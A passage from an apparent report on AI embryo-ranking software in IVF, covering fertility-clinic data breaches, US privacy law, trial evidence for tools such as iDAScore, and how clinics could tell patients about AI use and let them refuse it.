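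Genea obtained a court order against publishing or using the data, but the order did not keep the data offline. Such orders have little effect on criminals abroad, though they may deter newspapers and websites from repeating what they find. Patients first heard of suspicious activity through social media on 19 February, according to Phi Finney McDonald's *Genea 2025 data breach*, and Genea did not confirm to individuals that their own data were affected until July. Phi Finney McDonald, a law firm, has since complained to the Australian privacy regulator on behalf of patients. One patient told reporters that the breach was "emotionally devastating", and that fertility records were the part of his life he least wanted strangers to download (Lawyers Weekly's *Class action investigation launched into Genea data breach*).

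Monash IVF discovered a breach between 1 and 2 December 2026. The attackers tricked someone into giving them access and exploited a weakness in the website. The company said on 4 December that the attackers had copied health and treatment information about some patients, and possibly Medicare numbers and bank details. It did not yet know how many people were affected. This was at least the second attack on the company. Dissent (2019), in *AU*, passed on a report that scammers had got into staff email accounts in November 2019.

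American clinics have suffered similar attacks. In April 2021 attackers encrypted a server that held embryology data at Reproductive Biology Associates in Georgia, and the breach affected about 38,000 patients. The clinic said the attackers had confirmed deleting the data, but a security specialist quoted in ITPro's *Georgia fertility clinic breach exposes sensitive patient info* warned against trusting the attackers' claim. Fertility Centers of Illinois notified 79,943 patients after an attack the same year, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Almost 80,000 Patients Affected by Cyberattack on Fertility Centers of Illinois*. The attackers did not get into its medical record system, but they reached administrative files.

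The reports on these attacks do not list embryo images or AI datasets among the stolen material. The attackers targeted the clinics' ordinary systems, which would hold the same records without any AI project. An AI project increases the risk of theft if it creates another identifiable copy of the records. It can also add to the harm of an earlier theft. If thieves took only an appointment list with names, dates and ages, they could match it against a published research dataset that kept exact dates and learn how each woman's treatment ended.

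### American law after the 2024 privacy rule

In April 2024 HHS amended the HIPAA privacy rule to protect records of reproductive care, including IVF. The amendment barred clinics, hospitals and insurers from releasing records to anyone who wanted to investigate or penalise a person for seeking, providing or helping with care that was lawful where it took place. People who requested such records for a court case or a police inquiry often had to sign a statement that they did not intend to investigate or penalise anyone for such care.

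The amendment lasted about a year. Carmen Purl, a family doctor in Texas, sued HHS, and on 18 June 2025 federal judge Matthew Kacsmaryk struck down almost all of the amendment nationwide. He held that HHS had exceeded its authority and interfered with state laws on reporting child abuse.

IVF records now have the same federal protection as other medical records. HIPAA lets a clinic release them in response to a court order, a warrant or some other official requests, without any special test for reproductive care. Investigators could also seek records from a software developer, which HIPAA usually does not bind. Some states have added protections. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, requires many companies outside HIPAA to get consent before they collect or share consumers' health data, including data on reproductive care.

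IVF is legal in every state, so IVF patients face less risk of prosecution than people who have had abortions. But the law may change after the data are collected. In February 2024 Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful death law. Several clinics stopped treatment until legislators gave them immunity a few weeks later. In a state that took the same view, a training set like iDAScore's, which consists mostly of images of embryos that laboratories discarded, could be used as evidence in court. A developer that never received names or dates would have much less identifying information to hand over.

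HHS still enforces HIPAA's general security rules. In April 2026 it announced a settlement with a network of women's health clinics that had not properly assessed its security risks. Attackers may have copied the records of 37,989 people (HHS's *OCR settles four ransomware investigations*). The network paid $320,000, or about $8 a person, more than five years after it reported the attack. A penalty that small and late is unlikely to change how a clinic spends its money.

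### Protections tried in IVF

In 2024 Chinese researchers published FedEmbryo, a federated learning system for embryo assessment. Clinics label embryos for different purposes, so each trains a shared part of the model and separate parts for its own tasks. The server adjusts the weight of each clinic and task based on how training is going. The model judged embryos' appearance and predicted live births better than models trained at single clinics. This gives clinics a good reason to join, but it doesn't show that the system protects patients' privacy.

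Federated training in IVF protects privacy least at small clinics, because an update based on few patients reveals more about each of them. At 600 collections a year and the average of 5.7 embryos per cycle in iDAScore's dataset, the clinic in the example would produce about 3,400 films annually. If it transferred the same share of embryos as in that dataset, only about 430 of the films would have a known outcome.

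Differential privacy would have to protect each couple rather than each embryo, because one couple may have six embryos in the data. If the developer treats every frame of an embryo film as a separate example, the couple gets almost no guaranteed protection.

Synthetic embryo images have been useful for simple tasks. In 2025 Oriana Presacan and colleagues trained image generators on real embryo images, then used the generated images to train a model to recognise stages of development, such as four cells or eight. The model classified 92 per cent of real images correctly after training only on synthetic ones, compared with 94.5 per cent after training only on real ones and 97 per cent after training on both. Recognising a stage is much easier than predicting a pregnancy, so these results don't show that synthetic images could train a tool to rank embryos.

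Synthetic images also replace the data that carries the least privacy risk. Even if a generator copies an embryo image exactly, a stranger can learn almost nothing about the parents from the copy. Synthetic treatment records would do more for privacy, but they are harder to make well. If the generator gets the relation between age, diagnosis and outcome slightly wrong, a model trained on those records will learn the error.

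Local processing means running the finished tool on a computer inside the clinic, so that the supplier never receives the patient's images. It protects the patients whose embryos the tool ranks, but not those whose data trained it. A tool built into the incubator's software may still send images to the supplier, so clinics need to ask where the images go and whether the contract lets the supplier keep them to train the next version.

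### Private datasets and independent checks

The most common protection is to keep the data private. AlSaad and colleagues found 77 studies, published before the end of May 2024, that applied deep learning to time-lapse films of embryos. Seventy-six used only private data, and the other combined private and public data.

This keeps strangers from getting linked records, but it also stops other researchers from checking the results. *Artificial Intelligence in Routine IVF Practice* notes that embryo models often do worse at clinics they weren't trained on. Outsiders can't look for the cause without the data, and the papers often leave out basic facts. Sixty-three of the 77 did not give the women's ages, even though embryo tools may work differently for older patients and an average age would not identify anyone. Thirty-eight did not say how many patients or cycles they covered. Readers of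 those papers can't easily tell whether embryos from one couple ended up in both the training and the test data, which would make a model look better than it is.

Private data can still be used for outside research. Hammer and colleagues offer theirs on reasonable request, under an agreement with the hospital group. Researchers can also bring the model to the data, as Rodriguez and colleagues did when they ran three existing scoring models, two of them versions of iDAScore, on 70,456 embryos from several outside clinics. A professional society or regulator could make this routine by holding films and outcomes in a secure environment, running each company's tool on them and publishing the results by age band. Patients' records would stay in that environment, and clinics would have performance figures produced independently of the seller.

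## Telling IVF patients that AI ranks their embryos

Independent performance figures would also help patients, who will probably ask whether the software works when they learn that it ranks their embryos. More clinics need to answer that question every year. Chang (2026) reports in *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* that the share of IVF professionals who use AI for any purpose rose from 24.8 per cent in 2022 to 53.2 per cent in 2025.

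### What the score is and who decides

Embryologists usually grade a five-day embryo by eye, giving it a number for how far it has expanded and a letter each for the quality of the cells that become the fetus and those that become part of the placenta. An embryo-ranking tool turns the images into a single score, and clinics normally transfer the highest-scoring embryo first.

Patients can easily misread an embryo's score. In a randomised trial of iDAScore (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024, *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*), the embryos transferred in the software's group had a median score of 9.3 and a maximum of 9.9. A woman who hears that her embryo scored 9.3 might expect a 93 per cent chance of pregnancy, but fewer than half the women in that group became pregnant. A clinic that quotes the score should also give the pregnancy rate.

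Suppliers usually describe the score as advice. For example, the FDA cleared Alife Health's Embryo Predict as an aid for embryos that an embryologist has already judged suitable for transfer, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Alife Health Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Embryo Assessment Tool*. But the embryologist may just follow the score. Koplin and colleagues point out that people tend to give too much weight to automated advice. They add that if software consistently did better than embryologists, embryologists might have a duty to follow it, and it would then be a decision aid in name only. So telling a patient that an embryologist makes the final decision may be accurate but not very informative. A clinic could tell her more by saying how often its embryologists reject the embryo the software ranked highest.

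It also matters whether the score only sets the order of transfer or helps to decide which embryos the clinic keeps. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026*, a review, points out that the order can't change a patient's total chance of a birth if she has her frozen embryos transferred one at a time and eventually receives every viable one. The order matters a good deal for patients who stop sooner because they run out of money or give up after several failures. Discarding a healthy embryo is worse, because nobody can reverse it. In the iDAScore trial, a high score could lead a clinic to freeze an embryo it would otherwise have discarded, but a low score never led it to discard one.

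### What the trials found

Illingworth and colleagues recruited 1,066 women under 42 at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe, each with at least two embryos at a suitable stage on day five. An embryologist first chose the best embryo by eye. The researchers then assigned half the women to receive that embryo and half to receive the one with the highest iDAScore. The women and their doctors did not learn which method had been used until after the transfer.

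In the iDAScore group, 248 of 533 women (46.5 per cent) had a pregnancy confirmed by a heartbeat on a scan, compared with 257 of 533 (48.2 per cent) in the group without it. The researchers wanted to show that iDAScore was non-inferior, which they defined as no more than five percentage points worse. They could not, because their results were compatible with anything from 7.7 points worse to 4.3 points better. The live birth rate was 39.8 per cent with iDAScore and 43.5 per cent without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

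The trial was too small to settle the question, partly because the embryologists' group did much better than the 35.4 per cent the researchers had planned for. They estimate that a new trial would need about 7,800 participants. The trial did not show that the software was harmful, but it could not rule out a loss of several pregnancies per 100 women. ASRM's *Artificial intelligence in the in vitro fertilization laboratory* (2026), a committee opinion, therefore goes too far when it concludes that the trial "showed no harm" from AI selection.

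The researchers could compare the software's choice with the embryologist's for 523 women in the iDAScore group. Both picked the same embryo for 344 of them, about two in three, so the software did not change those women's first transfer. The researchers did not run iDAScore in the other group, so they couldn't directly compare the two methods' results when they disagreed.

Results differed between fresh and frozen transfers. In fresh transfers, 48.1 per cent of the iDAScore group became pregnant, compared with 44.5 per cent of the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Among women who had all their embryos frozen first, the rates were 49.5 per cent in the iDAScore group and 61.3 per cent in the other. Illingworth and colleagues say this gap may also be due to chance, although it was statistically significant at the usual threshold. A woman who plans to freeze all her embryos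 would have good reason to want to know this.

iDAScore's clear benefit was saving the laboratory time. In a smaller comparison of 38 patients, choosing an embryo took 21 seconds with iDAScore and 208 seconds by eye. Vitrolife, which makes iDAScore, paid for the trial, and its employees helped design it and write the report. Independent organisations collected and analysed the data.

The trial tested always following the score, so clinics that treat the score as advice have less direct evidence to offer patients. Illingworth and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which embryologists used a different algorithm alongside their own grading on day three. That trial found no difference in ongoing pregnancies.

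A later trial, LOTUS, had a better result. Chang reports that it tested software that scores a still image, with 442 patients at seven American clinics. Pregnancy rates were 72.9 per cent with the software and 68.0 per cent without it, and the trial met its test of non-inferiority. The results come from a conference report, and the trial was too small to show that the software was better. LOTUS is probably the trial behind the clearance of Embryo Predict, because that trial also took place at seven American centres and had 440 patients. Pregnancy rates in both groups were much higher than in the iDAScore trial, which suggests that the clinics treated different kinds of patients. Chang concludes that clinics should judge each product on its own evidence, so a clinic can't reassure patients about one tool by citing a trial of another.

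The registration *Noninvasive Implantation Potential vs Morphology-Based Selection in IVF Single Blastocyst Transfer* (2026) describes another trial, which will compare grading by eye with a ranking that combines AI and a chromosome test on the fluid around the embryo, in 520 participants. Because the trial tests the AI and the chromosome test together, it may not show what the AI adds.

Clinics should be careful about telling older women that AI helps them most. The claim rests on one Japanese group of patients, in which a Vitrolife tool called KIDScore had an AUC of 0.596 for women under 35 and 0.768 for those aged 43 or over. Chang treats the claim as a hypothesis. In the iDAScore trial, women over 35 had similar results with the software (37.3 per cent) and without it (39.0 per cent).

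A low score is also a weaker sign of failure than patients might fear. EMJ's *AI in Embryology Expanding Beyond Embryo Selection* (2026), a report from a European fertility congress, describes a clinic where embryos that looked good but scored low led to pregnancy in 42.8 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent for the clinic as a whole.

### The case for telling patients and letting them refuse

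Koplin and colleagues first set out the argument that clinics need not mention the software. On this argument, patients agree to embryo selection when they begin IVF, and someone has to choose an embryo with or without software. If an embryologist still decides, the software is one more aid. Cohen made a similar argument about AI that advises doctors.

Disagreement rates strengthen this argument. Alife cites research in which fertility specialists disagreed about the best embryo 34.6 per cent of the time, and in the iDAScore trial the software and the embryologist disagreed for 34.2 per cent of women. Using the software may therefore change which embryo is chosen first about as often as using a different embryologist would, and clinics don't usually ask patients to approve the embryologist on duty.

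Some patients object to AI itself, whichever embryo it picks, and they may object more strongly to its use in having a child than in reading a scan. Koplin and colleagues think it hardly matters whether such objections are well founded. Doctors respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion even when the patient could die as a result. Koplin and colleagues see no good reason to override a strong objection to AI in embryo assessment, where much less is at stake for the patient's health.

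The comparison with blood transfusion supports a patient's right to refuse AI ranking more strongly than it supports a clinic's duty to disclose it, because a Jehovah's Witness already knows that hospitals use blood. But IVF patients are unlikely to be able to use a right to refuse if the clinic doesn't tell them that AI ranks their embryos.

It is also easier to let patients refuse AI in IVF than in radiology. Refusing AI on a chest X-ray may make the reading less accurate, but nobody has shown that refusing AI embryo ranking lowers a patient's chance of having a child.

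### A clinic with no embryologist free

Koplin and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a clinic has no embryologist available to grade embryos by hand, so a patient who objects to the software would have to go elsewhere. They leave open whether clinics have a moral duty to keep manual assessment available.

Staff time is a weak reason not to offer patients grading by eye instead of by AI. Grading by eye took 208 seconds per patient in the iDAScore trial. At that rate, a clinic that collects eggs from 600 women a year would spend about 35 hours a year grading every patient's embryos by eye on day five. If 5 per cent of patients refused the software, grading their embryos would take less than two hours a year. A second check on day six would double that.

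During a temporary shortage, the clinic could instead freeze the embryos until an embryologist returns, or have an embryologist at another clinic grade the time-lapse films remotely. Freezing delays the patient's transfer and remote grading sends her films to more people, so she should be the one to choose.

The problem is more serious if the clinic's staff have lost the skill of grading embryos by hand. Koplin and colleagues warn that embryologists who rely on software may become worse at manual grading, and that they also need the skill to check the software and to take over when it fails. Clinics therefore have a reason to keep grading some embryos by hand even if no patient ever objects. A clinic that can't offer manual grading should say so before a patient pays for treatment or starts taking hormones, while she can still go elsewhere.

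### Interpretable models and the reply from accuracy

Many embryo-ranking tools are black boxes: nobody can follow how they reach a score. Afnan, Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization*, argue that developers should instead build interpretable models, whose reasoning an embryologist can check. Such a model might show the embryologist similar past embryos with known outcomes, or add up points for a few measured features.

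One argument against black-box models is that they can look accurate for the wrong reason. Suppose a model has learned only to guess the woman's age from the embryo's picture. It scores embryos from 28-year-olds higher than those from 43-year-olds, and because younger women become pregnant more often, it seems to predict pregnancy well. But it is useless to a couple choosing between six embryos from the same woman. An embryologist who could see the model's reasoning might notice this problem, or notice that a change of camera setting had distorted its scores.

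A black-box model can also rank embryos in ways that a patient would reject. Male and female embryos may develop at slightly different speeds, so a model could favour one sex without anyone intending it. The iDAScore trial found no significant difference in the proportion of boys, which was 53.5 per cent in the software's group and 58.6 per cent in the other, but it was too small to detect a slight preference. Afnan and colleagues also fear "machine paternalism", in which embryologists follow a recommendation they can't question and patients lose their part in the decision.

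The main reply, reported by Koplin and colleagues, comes from the philosopher Alex John London. He argues that accuracy should come first because less accurate models lead to worse results for patients. Like Cohen with aspirin, he points out that doctors prescribe lithium without knowing how it works. He calls a blanket preference for models people can understand a "lethal prejudice" when the alternative is more accurate. Requiring AI rankings to be explainable may also be a double standard, since embryologists can't always fully explain their own choices.

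London's argument depends on the black box being more accurate, but no trial has shown that an embryo-ranking black box does better than grading by eye. Afnan and colleagues saw no reason to expect interpretable models to do worse. *A brief history of artificial intelligence embryo selection* cites emerging evidence that black boxes have done worse than more interpretable models. No good trial evidence shows that either kind raises the birth rate, so the choice between them remains open. If they perform about equally, the model that embryologists can check is the better choice, as Koplin and colleagues also conclude.

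Clinics don't need to settle this dispute before telling patients about the software. Afnan and colleagues concede that the basis of a prediction, such as how fast the cells divide, is not what matters to a patient's decision, and that she mainly needs to know the risks, the benefits and how certain they are. A clinic can tell her these things even if its software is a black box, but it should add that nobody can tell her exactly why the software ranked one embryo above another.

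### What patients and professionals say

For *Two sides of the same algorithm*, Webb, Whittaker and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten IVF patients and ten professionals or regulators in Australia between April and July 2023. Both groups wanted clinics to tell patients when they use AI to assess embryos. Most patients were open to this use of AI as long as an embryologist had the final say. Some also wanted to know about the software's limits, any known bias, and how the clinic would use and store the scores. One patient thought that "it doesn't really matter" if the baby is healthy, but that people should still know about a bias.

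Patients and professionals both feared that the software would reject an embryo that could have become a child. One professional also doubted the scores because the way staff set up the dish can affect them, so a poor score may reflect the set-up and not the embryo. Some professionals suggested explaining the software when patients sign their consent forms, and one wanted to give as much information as possible "without freaking them out".

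The interviewees disagreed about who should be responsible for a mistake. Most professionals and several patients said the clinic. Other patients said the manufacturer, and one thought a patient couldn't hold the laboratory responsible because grading is subjective. A clinic that doesn't explain who is responsible will therefore leave some patients mistaken about this.

All the participants were willing to contribute data to improve the software if clinics protected their privacy. They might be less willing now, because the interviews took place before the theft of patient records from Genea in 2025. The interviews also took place before the iDAScore trial reported its results. The study is good evidence of the questions patients ask, but it can't show how common each view is, because the sample was small, most participants lived in one state, and the team recruited them through its own networks,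 parenting forums and social media.

Chang reports a survey of 200 fertility patients by Cromack and colleagues, in which 55 per cent generally supported AI in medicine but only 46 per cent trusted reproductive care informed by AI. The patients also wanted to know why software had ranked one embryo above another. Even if the 200 were a random sample of patients, the 46 per cent could be off by about seven points either way. The other 54 per cent would not necessarily refuse the software, since some may have been undecided.

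Staff may not be ready to answer patients' questions about AI. Webb and colleagues cite a survey of 702 embryologists in 90 countries, in which 73.4 per cent were open to using AI and 46 per cent had ethical, legal or social concerns about it. Embryologists' knowledge of AI varied, so clinics would need to train the staff who explain it to patients.

### What companies tell patients

Patients often search online before their first appointment, and the information they find is one-sided. Du and Zhang (2026), in *AI-assisted IVF company websites*, examined the websites of 21 companies that sell AI tools for IVF, most of them for assessing embryos, eggs or sperm. All 21 described benefits, and none described a risk. Thirteen claimed greater accuracy, five claimed higher success rates, and four said their AI predicted outcomes better than experts. Seven gave the size of the dataset behind the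 product, and five mentioned how diverse it was.

Some accuracy figures may mislead patients even if they are correct. Afnan and colleagues give the example of IVY, a model with an AUC of 0.93 for predicting pregnancy. Most of the embryos in that study were so poor that any laboratory would have discarded them, and a model can easily score well by rejecting those. Patients need to know how well the tool chooses between good embryos, which is a much harder task. In iDAScore's training study, the AUC was about 0.95 across all embryos but only 0.67 among those that clinics had transferred.

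Thirteen companies linked to a privacy policy, but none of the policies covered the health data that the AI processes. Eight companies mentioned protections such as encryption elsewhere on their websites. Most of these companies sell to clinics, which normally have to tell patients what happens to their data, and this makes the gap less alarming. One company said that its policy did not cover data it handled for clinics, and it trained its algorithms on de-identified images and treatment records from partner clinics. A patient of one of those clinics would learn about this training only if she read the company's policy or the clinic told her.

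Du and Zhang collected most of this material in August 2023. They returned to the websites in June 2026, mainly to record what type of AI each company said it used, and found that two were no longer accessible. The figures therefore describe marketing from before the iDAScore trial and the first American clearances, and companies may have changed their wording since. Du and Zhang call some of the claims false. That is fair for a promise that software raises success rates by 15 per cent if no trial supports it, but a company could not have cited or ignored a trial whose results were not yet available.

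Du and Zhang recommend separate privacy policies for AI, explanations that a lay reader can follow, and an outside ethics board to check companies' claims before they are published. The board would help most, since patients can't check an accuracy figure themselves.

### Professional bodies and regulators

ASRM's 2026 opinion advises laboratories to proceed with caution and calls for more trials before clinics adopt AI widely. It says the advantages of AI grading are for now "purely to benefit workflow in the laboratory", and it lists data ownership and the black-box problem among the questions AI raises. But it gives no guidance on telling patients that AI is used, and the society's 2023 ethics opinion on consent to IVF doesn't mention AI, so an American clinic could follow both documents and use the software without telling patients.

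Patients could reasonably want to know about the statement on workflow. If the software mainly benefits the laboratory, the clinic has an interest in using it that the patient may not share, especially if the clinic charges her extra. Koplin and colleagues warn that clinics already sell optional extras with little evidence to support them, and that selling AI ranking without a real benefit would arguably be exploitative.

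The UK's HFEA gives patients more help on whether the technology works. It publishes ratings of treatment extras, and Du and Zhang report that it rates time-lapse incubators with automated analysis "black" for improving the chance of pregnancy, because no established evidence shows an effect. It has also made AI a theme of its clinic inspections, which gives inspectors a chance to ask what clinics tell patients. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology warns that clinics often market extras such as time-lapse imaging in ways that may mislead patients. These ratings and warnings can help a patient decide whether to pay for a tool, but she still has to find out whether her clinic uses one.

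### What an adequate disclosure contains

Afnan and colleagues want clinics to get fully informed consent from every patient whose embryos they select with AI. Separate consent would be excessive for an X-ray, but it is more reasonable in IVF because the clinic has weeks to explain and many people regard the choice of embryo as more personal than the reading of a scan. Given that trials have shown no benefit to patients, a clear notice with an easy way to refuse would also be defensible, and it would accommodate the same objections with less paperwork.

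The clinic should explain the software before treatment starts, because the embryos are ready by day five and a patient who first hears about AI that morning has little time to think. Afterwards, the clinic can report what the software did. US Fertility (2025), a network of more than 100 American clinics, has announced that each patient will receive an AI-driven laboratory report with images and grades of her embryos. Such a report could also show which embryo the software ranked highest and whether the embryologist agreed.

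The table gives possible wording for a clinic that uses iDAScore. The clinic would have to adapt the wording to its own practice and should promise only what it does.

| What to cover | Possible wording | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | "Software scores films of your embryos and suggests which one to transfer first." | Patients and professionals interviewed by Webb and colleagues wanted to know |
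| Who decides | "An embryologist makes the choice. Last year our embryologists chose a different embryo for 12 in 100 patients." | Koplin and colleagues warn that staff may simply follow the score |
| Evidence | "In a trial, 248 of 533 women became pregnant when the software chose and 257 of 533 when an embryologist chose. The software could be slightly better or somewhat worse." | Afnan and colleagues ask for benefits and harms as shown by trials; the figures are from Illingworth and colleagues |
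| Limits | "The trial left out women aged 42 or over and women using donated eggs. Nobody can say exactly why the software prefers one embryo." | Afnan and colleagues ask clinics to explain limitations and unknowns |
| Discarded embryos | "We never discard an embryo because of its score." | The main fear in the interviews by Webb and colleagues |
| Data | "The films stay in our laboratory. The supplier does not receive them or use them for training." | Du and Zhang found no privacy terms for these data on company websites |
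| Refusal | "You can ask us to choose without the software. This will not cost more or delay your treatment." | Koplin and colleagues support refusal; Chang asks whether patients can refuse without penalty or pressure |
| Cost and benefit | "The software saves our staff about three minutes per patient. We do not charge for it." | ASRM finds that the advantages are for the laboratory |
| Responsibility | "The clinic is responsible for the choice of embryo." | Patients interviewed by Webb and colleagues disagreed about this |

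All of this fits on one page. The row on data covers only the patient's own treatment, since permission to train AI on her films is a separate matter. The notice should not ask her to accept the risk of the software's mistakes, because the clinic can check the score and she cannot.
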